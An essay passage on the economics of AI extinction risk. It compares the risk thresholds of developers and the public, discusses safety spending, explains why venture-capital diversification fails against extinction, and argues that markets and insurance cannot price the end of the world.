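The leaders of the main AI companies are mostly in their forties and fifties and can afford excellent medical care, so their age alone doesn't give them reason to accept an unusually high risk of death. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to have the most to gain from an early launch. A rich and healthy founder has little in common with them, although he may be more confident than they are that the treatments will work.

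### The replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's simple model shows only when launching would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. He doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk, and he writes that the whole analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis leaves out future generations, which he planned to consider separately.

Häggström finds the omission indefensible, especially from Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the value of the far future. Steven Levy of *Wired* raised a similar objection in an interview with Bostrom, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. Levy said that people have always died, but after an extinction nobody else would be born. Bostrom answered that he was asking what would be best for people who already exist.

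Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. These are serious objections to using the model as a guide for society. They are much weaker evidence that a selfish developer would hold back, because he doesn't care about future generations or about anyone's consent.

Häggström's remaining objection bears on self-interest. He thinks that ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people's first reactions to strange questions are unreliable. But the objection fits the evidence that people want much more than years of life. Many want their children to outlive them or the world they know to continue. A developer with such wishes would lose more than his own remaining years if humanity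 went extinct, so he would accept less risk.

Bostrom considers concern for other living people and suspects that it roughly cancels out. A grandparent may want to delay for the sake of a grandchild with decades to live, while a grandchild may want to hurry for the sake of a grandparent. That seems reasonable as an average over the population, but less convincing for a particular founder with young children and no dying relatives.

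The simple model also assumes little medical progress without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would be a reason to wait longer. If a developer thought he had an even chance of getting the same 1,400 years by other means, possibly through a safer competitor, he would be risking an average of 720 years of life, and his threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

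A longer life is therefore the strongest reason for a rich, selfish person to accept a serious risk of extinction. But it gives him a reason to prefer his own reckless project to a more careful one elsewhere only if the careful one would produce a cure for ageing too late for him. The cure could also save billions of other people, so a developer who gambles for a longer life may have interests closer to theirs than one who gambles for money or glory.

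## When a developer would accept more extinction risk than society

A developer's willingness to risk extinction is a problem for everyone else only if they would accept less risk than the developer would. The fact that the developer risks one life while society risks eight billion doesn't by itself show that they would.

Jones writes his first model from the standpoint of a planner who chooses for the whole population. Let $N$ be the number of people, $\delta$ the chance that one more year of running a dangerous AI system kills them all, $g$ the growth in consumption that the year brings, $v$ the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and $\rho$ the discount rate. The planner keeps the system running as long as

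$$\delta\,\frac{N}{\rho}\,v\;\le\;g\,\frac{N}{\rho}$$

The planner accepts the same risk for eight billion people as for any one of them. Everyone who would die in the bad outcome would be richer in the good one, so the size of the population scales the loss and the gain equally and cancels out.

A gap opens when people share the losses more equally than the gains. Everyone dies in an extinction, while success may enrich a few people enormously and the rest only slightly. If person $i$ gains $G_i$ in utility from success and loses $L_i$ if everyone dies, society's acceptance threshold is

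$$x_{\text{social}}=\frac{\sum_i G_i}{\sum_i (G_i+L_i)}$$

The developer's private threshold is the same fraction with only his own gain and loss in it.

### A founder and everyone else

The founder in the earlier example consumes 1,000 times as much as the average American and would consume 100,000 times as much if he won. Suppose his success would also raise everyone else's consumption by 10%, and treat everyone else as an average American. With log utility, each person's utility would rise from 6 to 6.095, so they would accept up to a 1.6% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it would rise to 6.091, and they would accept up to 1.5%. The results are close because the change in consumption is small. Under both assumptions, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a tenth of a year's consumption is worth about a sixtieth of a year of life. Including the founder makes no visible difference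 to the total because he is one person in eight billion.

The founder's own threshold was 26% with log utility, about 17 times the public's. With γ = 2 it was 0.014%, about a hundredth of the public's, so if the true risk were 1%, society would want him to go ahead and he would refuse. The common worry that founders will take too much risk therefore depends on how much a very rich man still values more money, and on his chance of winning. With log utility and a one-in-ten chance of winning, his threshold falls to 3.4%, about twice the public's.

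Some evidence supports the more worrying case. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cites studies in which people's willingness to pay for safety rises by 0.5–1% when their income rises by 1%. That implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. At γ = 0.5, the founder would accept an 89% risk if he were certain to win, while the public's threshold would still be 1.6%. But applying evidence about ordinary incomes to someone who spends $40 million a year is doubtful, and equally so for γ = 0.5 and γ = 2.

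The public is also much poorer than the average American. With log utility this makes little difference, since someone who consumes $8,000 a year would still accept only a 2.1% extinction risk for a 10% rise in consumption. The γ = 2 curve breaks down for much of the world, because it makes life worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year.

Even if everyone stood to gain the same amount, the people in charge might be less averse to risk than the public. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept for AI that raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the maximum is 45% if risk aversion (γ) is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and 0.001% if it is 2. (The paper's text prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028,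 or 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner expect a few politicians or chief executives to make the decision, and think such people's careers suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. A leader with γ = 1 would accept about 160 times as much risk as a public with γ = 1.5 would.

That description of leaders is based on impression rather than measurement. The thresholds also depend heavily on how one values life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, which implies that at γ = 2 people today already have more than 99.99% of the maximum possible utility. Jones bases his estimate on what people pay for safety and gets 86%, so his planner has more left to gain.

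### Longer lives, for everyone or for a few

Success might also bring longer lives. The next table assumes that everyone has 40 years left and that distant years count as much as near ones. It also assumes that the founder is certain to get his hundredfold rise in consumption and that everyone else gets a 10% rise.

| Extra years of life from success | Public, γ = 1 | Founder, γ = 1 | Public, γ = 2 | Founder, γ = 2 |
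|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 26% | 1.5% | 0.014% |
| 5 years for everyone | 12% | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| 40 years for everyone | 51% | 63% | 51% | 50% |
| 40 years for the founder only | 1.6% | 63% | 1.5% | 50% |

When everyone gets the extra years, the founder and the public would accept nearly the same extinction risk, particularly at γ = 2, because the founder's fortune hardly affects his choice and he values the years about as much as anyone else does. If he alone gets the extra years, bounded utility no longer limits him to a low risk, and he would accept 50% while the public would accept 1.5%.

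A real treatment would probably fall somewhere in between. A company that could slow ageing would have good commercial reasons to sell the treatment widely, but the first patients might be rich, and many old people would die before the price came down.

### People who have not been born

A planner may care about future generations, whom a selfish developer ignores. Jones considers AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption but no extra years of life. At γ = 2, giving the future more weight lowers the highest extinction risk the planner would accept from 7.1% to 3.1%, and this limit falls to zero as the planner stops discounting the future. People would eventually grow rich without AI, so the gamble risks an endless future for a temporary advantage.

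If the same AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. He shows that the threshold can be high without faster growth. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, twice as many would be alive at any time, and a planner who valued them all would accept a 50% risk. But if the Earth could support only a fixed number of people at once, longer lives would require fewer births, so the total number of years lived would stay the same and the threshold would fall back towards zero. Concern for the future therefore widens the gap between society and a selfish developer unless longer lives also make the population larger.

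Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10 million billion future people in a conservative estimate by Bostrom raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. Häggström thinks such calculations are an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years.

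Extinction may also be worse for the living than an equal risk of ordinary death. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that having children partly insures people against their own deaths, because someone they care about survives them. No one can insure against extinction that way. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones grants that many people would not. If extinction is worse, both society and a developer with children would accept less risk of it.

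### Who can afford to wait

A developer and society may also disagree about when to launch, because an actor who faces more danger while waiting should accept a higher launch risk. Under the earlier timing rule, if research cuts launch risk by 10% a year and humanity's background risk is assumed to be 0.1% a year, humanity as a whole should wait until launch risk falls to about 1%. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%. It should launch when launch risk falls to about 9%, which happens 22 years earlier.

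Humanity would have a 91% chance of surviving the early launch. If everyone waited, the chance of surviving both the 22 years and the later launch would be about 97%. The government can prefer the early date even without a convex payoff if it faces more danger than humanity as a whole and cares mainly about its own survival.

### People with ordinary values

Most developers presumably care about other people to some extent. Let $A$ be the weight a founder gives to everyone else's interests combined, where his own count as 1. If $A=10$, he treats the other eight billion people as if they were ten people who mattered as much as he does. With no extra years of life, his thresholds are then:

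| Weight on everyone else, $A$ | Founder, γ = 1 | Founder, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.014% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 1.5% |

Concern for others lowers the extinction risk a developer would accept under log utility, but raises it when γ = 2, because that concern leads him to value what the public would gain. Very little concern for each stranger is enough to close most of the gap between the risk he would accept and the risk society would. At $A=100$, he values one stranger's interests at about an eighty-millionth of his own.

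People don't usually care eight billion times as much about humanity as about one person. In Grace's example for AI Impacts, someone values humanity's future at less than ten careers, and many people seem to think this way. Suppose he values it at nine careers and would lose half of his own by calling off the project. He would then go ahead whenever the risk to humanity is below 5.6%.

Grace applies the same reasoning to customers. Someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. He believes that such systems are gradually taking control away from humanity, and he cares about that, but his own purchase hardly matters and he doesn't want to pay an extra $9,900 for the human lawyer. Suppose 100 million people make the same choice and together raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every life is valued at $10 million, each customer adds a tenth of a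 cent to his own expected losses and $8 million to humanity's total.

Grace gives several reasons to expect many such situations. The harm may come decades after the decision, people value benefits to future strangers much less than immediate benefits to themselves, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity survives in the long run. The second reason is plausible because people rarely send large parts of their wealth to poorer strangers who would gain more from it.

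How long a disaster is delayed matters most for the argument about developers, because a founder who dies before the disaster risks nothing of his own. Grace was writing in 2022, and Häggström reports that many experts now expect superintelligence within years. If they are right, a disaster would kill a middle-aged founder too. Grace's argument then explains less about founders, though it still applies to customers, employees and investors who each add very little to the risk.

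### If someone else would build it anyway

If a developer believes his rivals will create most of the danger whatever he does, he counts only the risk he adds. Ten developers who each add a 1% risk of extinction create a combined risk of 9.6%. Each may find his own 1% worth taking, but a public that accepts a total risk of 1.5% from the technology would want at most one of them to proceed.

Even a developer who cared equally about everyone would count only the risk his own project adds, because that is all his decision changes. His answer can differ from society's because he decides only for himself, while society would decide for all developers at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the racing companies as facing a collective action problem, to the extent that they fear catastrophe. Under an enforceable agreement,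 each company would compare everyone building superintelligence with no one building it, rather than comparing joining the race with staying out while the others continue.

A developer might even think he is making the world safer. If a rival would launch with a 20% risk of extinction and he could launch first with a 10% risk, his launch would be good for everyone, provided he has both numbers right. Häggström recounts that founders have often believed something similar. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI led others to start Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been sincere, but the race gained a competitor every time. Häggström accepts that such beliefs help explain the companies' conduct but does not think they excuse it.

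### A disaster the developer would survive

At γ = 2, the founder was cautious only because he might die. Suppose instead that his AI system would cause a pandemic that killed a billion people and made his shares worthless. With $280 million in cash, like each of Anthropic's founders after the share offering, he could still spend $7 million a year for 40 years. The table compares his thresholds with those of a public that gains 10% in consumption from success. It leaves out the economic damage to survivors.

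| Disaster | Public, γ = 1 | Founder, γ = 1 | Public, γ = 2 | Founder, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1.6% | 26% | 1.5% | 0.014% |
| A billion die, and he is as likely to die as anyone | 11% | 59% | 11% | 0.11% |
| A billion die, and he is sure to survive | 11% | 73% | 11% | 17% |

If the founder is sure to survive, he would accept more risk than the public under both curves. At γ = 2, his threshold is more than a thousand times his threshold for extinction. A one-in-eight chance of dying is enough to make him very cautious again. The argument is therefore most worrying for disasters that the rich can expect to escape, unless a court can take the founder's remaining money or his liberty.

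Lashkari lists catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power. The head of a leading AI company might expect to be among those who held that power. He would then see its concentration as a reward, even though society counts it as a loss, and a higher probability of it would make him more willing to go ahead.

### What society should spend on safety

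The gap also affects how much developers spend to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

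In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending level is 8.3%. These figures count only people now alive. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, the figure rises to 29.5%.

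Jones chose these inputs as illustrations, so he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. His case for large spending therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works, which the simulations can't test.

Lashkari adds that many proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast companies develop it, so society can't set a safety budget without considering its effect on development. He estimates that the US spends 0.6–1.2% of national income on fighting climate change, and that all American investment in AI was about 1% when he wrote. Jones's main case would have required spending about 16 times that investment on safety.

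The people in Jones's model are selfish, but they decide together. One person who paid his share alone would barely change his own risk. Together, 340 million Americans should be willing to pay $3.4 trillion for a precaution that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The founder would pay about $21 million for it with log utility and $11 billion with γ = 2. He may therefore spend far too little on safety even when he values his own life so highly that he refuses gambles the public would accept. Jones concludes that the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

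### What the public says it would accept

People surveyed about AI set a much stricter safety standard than any of these models implies. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year worldwide, a yearly risk of one in 53 million when spread over everyone on Earth. By comparison, a 1.5% chance of extinction means 120 million deaths on average. Noetel puts expert assessments of AI risk at least 4,000 times above the aviation level, and *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that AI experts put it 30,000 times above.

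The survey is better evidence of what people expect from companies than of how much risk they would accept for large benefits. Someone can endorse airline safety without saying what they would give up for it. People might answer differently if the question offered them another 40 years of life.

Other polling also suggests public concern about AI, but it doesn't give a threshold for acceptable risk. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast and that 46% think its risks outweigh its benefits. The organisation campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions warrants some caution.

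### Whether companies are moving too fast

Lashkari asks whether private decisions about AI are inefficient. They could be roughly right, because developers would die in an extinction like everyone else and would share in any cures. Most heads of large technology companies seem to want ordinary profits and market share, which hardly justify a serious risk of death. If they press ahead, they may think extinction is less likely than their critics do, or value the benefits more. Officials can also be too cautious, because a politician who slows AI down may win credit at home while people everywhere wait longer for its benefits.

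An impartial planner wouldn't always want to slow down either. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a six-month pause to Jones's model. The pause cuts the yearly risk of running the AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, but it delays the benefits, and in most of the cases modelled it leaves people worse off. The losses are around 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain is 3.3%. According to a correction published in August 2025, pauses of the best length are worthwhile in some cases where the original analysis had found no worthwhile pause. A brief pause that lowers the risk only slightly may be a mistake even when a longer one would be worthwhile.

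Competition is the main weakness in the case for the present pace. A slight lead may decide whether a company earns enormous profits or goes bankrupt, so executives who would each like to spend a year or two on safety testing might all skip it. If so, they would probably race as fast as they could while lobbying for rules that slowed everyone down. But such lobbying would be ambiguous evidence, because a company that is ahead may also want rules that keep its rivals behind.

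Developers' interests are probably close enough to the public's when a disaster would kill the developers too and everyone shares the benefits. Their interests differ much more when a disaster would leave the developers unharmed, or when several companies each add a little to the danger.

### Consent

All of these thresholds concern whether a bet is good for people, not whether anyone may make it on their behalf. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save his passengers five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A developer who takes such a risk without asking the public gives people less say than the driver gives his passengers.

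The objection holds even if the bet is good. A surgeon who correctly judges that an operation would benefit a patient still needs the patient's permission. People's thresholds also differ. Someone dying of an incurable disease might accept a 50% risk of extinction for a cure, while a healthy parent might accept none, and no developer can give each of them the level of risk they would accept. Society's threshold averages over people, so a bet that meets it may still be terrible for many of those it endangers.

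Häggström recognises that individual consent can't work as it does in medicine. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and any weaker rule would expose some people to risks they had refused. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A ban would also harm people who had not agreed to it, including patients who died waiting for a cure. Elections could at least give both groups a say, unlike a developer's private calculation.

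Voters would also have to decide whether the risk they accepted covered AI development as a whole or each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

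## How venture capital spreads its losses, and why extinction cannot be spread

Small risks of extinction add up when developers take them repeatedly. For investors in young companies, repetition can reduce risk, because a bet that will probably fail can become fairly safe if they make it many times. A *venture capital* fund pools money from investors such as pension funds and buys shares in many new companies. It can lose only what it pays for the shares, but there is no limit on what they may become worth. For example, the venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and the stake was worth over $4 billion by the time Sequoia sold it in 2005 (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, 2014).

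### One success and nine failures

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Nine return nothing, so the fund loses $90 million on them. The tenth returns 30 times the investment, or $300 million, so the fund triples its money overall. It would have broken even if the tenth had returned ten times the investment.

Real returns are almost as uneven. Kerr and colleagues studied American companies that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times their cost produced about half of all the money returned. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014), which uses data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures, reports that 65% of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 returned less than the sum invested. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t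 Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) uses Correlation's updated data and reports that fewer than 4% of financings over the previous decade had returned ten times their cost or more. All these percentages are approximate. Kerr and colleagues, for instance, had to assume a value for the many companies with unreported sale prices.

Even skilled investors struggle to pick winners. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1.

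An investor can instead hold many companies. If each has a 4% chance of returning ten times its cost, and their outcomes are independent, a portfolio of ten has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one such winner, and a portfolio of 100 has a 98% chance. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) tested this on 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online investment platform. It compared random portfolios of ten with an equal investment in all 1,808. Before fees, the broad investment beat 66% of the small portfolios. AngelList has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion follows from how rare the winners are.

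Othman also estimated how quickly large returns become rare. Among profitable investments, the chance of a return above $x$ times the cost falls roughly in proportion to

$$x^{-1.3}$$

so a return of at least 20 times is about 40% as common as one of at least 10 times. If the exponent were 1 or closer to zero, the average return would be infinite, and an investor who cared only about averages should buy at any price. Venture returns are not quite that extreme, but they come close.

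Holding many companies makes these long shots a tolerable investment. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which covers funds on Carta's platform, the median fund started in 2017 was worth 1.89 times what its investors had paid in. The top tenth were worth at least 4.08 times what their investors had paid in.

### The managers' share of the profit

The people who run a venture fund typically charge its investors about 2% a year and keep a fifth of the profit. If investors put in $I$ and the fund ends up worth $R$, the managers' share of the profit, leaving out the yearly fee, is

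$$0.2\,\max(R-I,\;0)$$

The managers' 20% share of profits is equivalent to a fifth of a call option on the fund, with the sum invested as the strike price. Suppose a $100 million fund can either finish at $150 million for certain or take a gamble with a 25% chance of finishing at $400 million and a 75% chance of finishing at nothing. The gamble cuts the fund's average value from $150 million to $100 million but raises the managers' average share from $10 million to $15 million.

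Managers who hope to raise another fund have a reason to refuse a bet that could lose everything, since few investors would return after such a loss. The yearly fee also makes a long career valuable. Similar restraints kept distressed oil companies cautious with their lenders' money. In venture capital, these restraints protect the fund's investors rather than bystanders.

The contract can also make the managers' payoff more convex. If a $100 million fund invests equally in ten companies, and nine fail while the tenth returns ten times its cost, the fund makes no profit and its managers receive no share. Investors on AngelList typically pay a fifth of the profit on each successful investment without subtracting their losses on the others, so they would owe $18 million on the same ten companies.

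### Paying in stages

Venture investors rarely provide all of a company's money at once. Each round of financing is a kind of call option, because it buys them the right, but not the obligation, to invest again later.

Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, after which the project's chance of success is 10%. The project is then worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after its cost. If the result is bad, the investor stops and saves the $110. A 10% chance of gaining $890 makes the test worth up to $89. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that a new technology's potential is almost impossible to know without such a sequence of investments.

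Paying in stages could also make a dangerous technology safer, because an investor could stop if an early test revealed the danger, but he might have no financial reason to stop. Suppose the test shows that the project is promising but that completing it would carry a 5% chance of killing everyone. Its average proceeds fall from $1,000 to $950, which still leaves an expected profit of $840 after its cost. The investor may refuse to continue because he wants to live, even though the expected profit favours going ahead.

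The test also has to be cheap enough to run early. Kerr and colleagues report that venture funds largely stopped backing renewable energy production because testing whether the technology worked required building large, expensive plants. If some dangers of AI appear only in the most capable systems, investors will have spent most of the money before they learn about those dangers.

### The founder's single bet

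A founder usually has one company, so he can't offset its failure with its rivals' successes. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) studied American founders backed by venture capital and found that almost three quarters received nothing when their company was sold, went public or closed.

Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, updated the study with data on about 180,000 founders from 1987 to 2021. They estimate that 84% receive nothing. In 74% of cases, the company fails or its investors take all the proceeds. In the other 26%, an individual founder has a 38% chance of having left without a payout. Founders still receive $7.2 million after tax on average, because the top 2% receive 80% of the money. The 84% may be somewhat too high, since the estimate assumes that founders who left early got nothing, and some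 had sold valuable shares privately.

Both studies calculate what the opportunity to found a company is worth in cash to someone who could take a salaried job instead. The table shows their results, in millions of dollars, for a person with $1 million in savings. Salaries are after tax, and a negative figure means the person would need compensation to give up the job.

| Risk aversion | Job pays $194,000: Hall and Woodward | Job pays $194,000: Azevedo and colleagues | Job pays $367,000: Hall and Woodward | Job pays $367,000: Azevedo and colleagues |
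|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| γ = 2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

The newer estimates are lower mainly because they cover a more recent period, and they also include more failures. In both studies, modest risk aversion removes most or all of the value of a gamble that looks excellent on average.

Investors and founders can therefore disagree about the same company. Suppose a fund has put in $10 million and can sell its stake for $20 million. If the company carries on instead, it has a 10% chance of making the stake worth $300 million and will otherwise fail. Carrying on is worth $30 million to the fund on average, so a fund with many such companies will prefer it. The founder would get $5 million from the sale, or a 10% chance of $75 million from carrying on. If he has $1 million in savings and logarithmic utility, he values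 that chance at only about $540,000 and prefers to sell. Selling some shares early, as Anthropic's founders did, makes a founder less cautious.

Founders can also want more risk than their investors do. Venture contracts often entitle investors to a minimum return before founders receive anything. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that founders' combined share was zero in 24% of the companies that were sold or went public. If investors are entitled to the first $50 million and a buyer offers $50 million, the founders get nothing from the sale and will prefer almost any long shot, like the owners of a nearly insolvent company.

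*Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* contrasts Hall and Woodward's result with the fact that more than 500,000 people a year start American firms with at least one employee. Most of those firms never seek venture capital, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that founders are less averse to risk than the standard model assumes, want something besides money, or overrate their chances. Any of these would make a founder more willing to accept a dangerous bet than a calculation based on γ = 2 implies.

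### When every holding disappears at once

Diversification works because companies usually fail for different reasons. Suppose an investor divides his money equally among $n$ companies. Each company's return has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two returns is $\rho$. The variance of his whole portfolio is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As an investor adds companies, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first, the *undiversifiable risk*, does not change. This risk affects all holdings at once, so adding more of them cannot reduce it.

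The table compares three investors. One owns a single AI company, another owns ten in equal amounts, and the third, a pension fund, has 30% of its money in those ten and the rest elsewhere. In the second row, AI shares fall by 80% and all other shares by 10%.

| What happens | Owner of one AI company | Owner of ten AI companies | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company fails | Loses 100% if it is his | Loses 10% | Loses 3% |
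| The AI sector falls | Loses 80% | Loses 80% | Loses 31% |
| Everyone dies | Loses everything, including his life | Loses everything, including his life | Loses everything, and its members die |

Owning ten AI companies protects an investor against the failure of one of them, but he needs assets outside AI to soften a fall in the whole sector. Nothing he could buy would help in an extinction, and this also makes it hard for market prices to reflect the risk. Hall and Woodward call the founder's risk "nondiversifiable" in a weaker sense, because ten founders could in principle spread their risks by exchanging shares. Exchanging shares would not spread the risk of extinction.

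Funds usually measure success by dividing the money they get back by the money they put in. This ratio is zero whether a company goes bankrupt or kills everyone. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of returning 30 times its cost and otherwise fails harmlessly. Another has a 10.1% chance of the same return, a 1% chance of causing extinction, and otherwise fails harmlessly. The first returns 3 times its cost on average and the second 3.03 times, so a fund that ranked projects by this ratio would choose the second.

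Spreading money over more projects can even increase the danger. An investor needs only one large success, but humanity needs every project to avoid catastrophe. If each project independently has a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of causing extinction, the odds are:

| Number of projects | Chance of at least one success | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99% |
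| 10 | 65% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 61% |

(The first column does not account for a success being worthless after an extinction.) The calculation exaggerates the danger of a real venture portfolio, because most young companies could not cause an extinction. The risks also may not be independent, because if one method of building AI is safe, every company that uses it may be safe. Buying existing shares from another investor does not add a project. But venture funds supply new money, and a fund that backs several competing AI laboratories may help create risks that its diversification cannot reduce.

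### Owners of a little of everything

Broadly diversified owners might restrain AI companies, because harm that one company does to the rest of the economy lowers the value of their other holdings. For example, a pension fund with $500 billion might have $5 billion of it in an AI company that is considering a risky project. The project would raise the company's value by 20% on average, a gain of $1 billion for the fund. It also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve the value of everything else the fund owns, an average loss of about $2.5 billion. The fund should therefore oppose the project, though an investor who owned only the AI company would support it.

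Such a fund may also have less interest in a race, because if it owns shares in all the competing companies, it gains little when one beats another. Tan's race model would not apply to an owner who controlled all the companies, because the owner could make them all wait.

However, broad owners also share in the benefits. If the project would raise the value of the pension fund's other holdings by 1% on average, that is worth another $5 billion, and the fund should support the project. Broad owners also count harm only if it lowers the value of what they own. Suppose the fund has a million members. A 1% risk of extinction costs it $5 billion on average if it counts only its assets, but $100 billion if it values each member's life at $10 million. The calculation leaves out people who own no shares.

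Shareholders' recent behaviour gives this theory little support. When Tesla's shareholders voted on Musk's award in November 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth in thousands of companies, opposed it because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on Musk. Those concerns were about Tesla as an investment, not about harm to the fund's other holdings. Shareholders approved the award anyway. A year later, Anthropic's shares opened about a third above their offering price despite the company's warning about uninsurable damages. These are only two episodes, and the opening price doesn't show how many buyers were broadly diversified.

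Even a worried pension fund would have limited power. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other shareholders on most matters. The fund could sell its Anthropic shares, but the sale would not change the company's plans.

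## Why markets cannot price extinction, and what interest rates show

If enough investors sold a dangerous company's shares, the price would fall and the company would find it harder to raise money. Investors sell shares in companies whose products might fail or whose factories might explode. They have much less reason to sell shares in a company that might kill everyone, because in that outcome no other investment would leave them better off.

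### Contracts that nobody could collect on

The price of an asset depends on what it will pay in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much people would value money in it. If an asset pays $Y$ on some later date, its price today is

$$P_Y=E[\,m\,Y\,]$$

where $m$ is the value of an extra dollar on that date compared with a dollar now. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that $m$ is zero after an extinction, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar.

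A *prediction market* cannot price extinction. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Suppose one contract pays $100 at the start of 2030 if everyone is dead, and another pays $100 if not. Even if every trader puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the first contract is worthless because no one would be alive to collect. The second is worth as much as a safe government bond that pays $100 on the same day, since the bond would also be useless to the dead. Anyone who read these prices as probabilities would conclude that the risk was zero.

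The same thing happens with any two assets, $Y$ and $Z$, that pay on the same date:

$$\frac{P_Y}{P_Z}=\frac{E[\,mY\mid\text{survival}\,]}{E[\,mZ\mid\text{survival}\,]}$$

The probability of extinction lowers the share prices of an AI company and a bakery in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their relative price. An investor who fears that the AI company will end the world therefore gains nothing by moving his money into the bakery. If the fear spread, people might save less and spend more, which would push down the price of all shares, but the bakery's would fall as much as the AI company's.

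The penalty would be far too small even if it fell on the right company. A 1% risk of extinction gives the owners of a $1.5 trillion company an expected loss of at most $15 billion. The expected loss for everyone on Earth is $800 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million.

Insurance fails for the same reason. An insurer could sell cover against extinction for a cent, because no one would survive to make a claim. Even a law requiring developers to buy this cover would therefore not deter them from risking extinction.

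### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can still bet on the end of the world if the one who expects it is paid in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017 and set out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. The bet covers only extinction by AI that nobody controls, but Caplan would have offered the same odds on extinction from any cause, since he couldn't collect after any of them.

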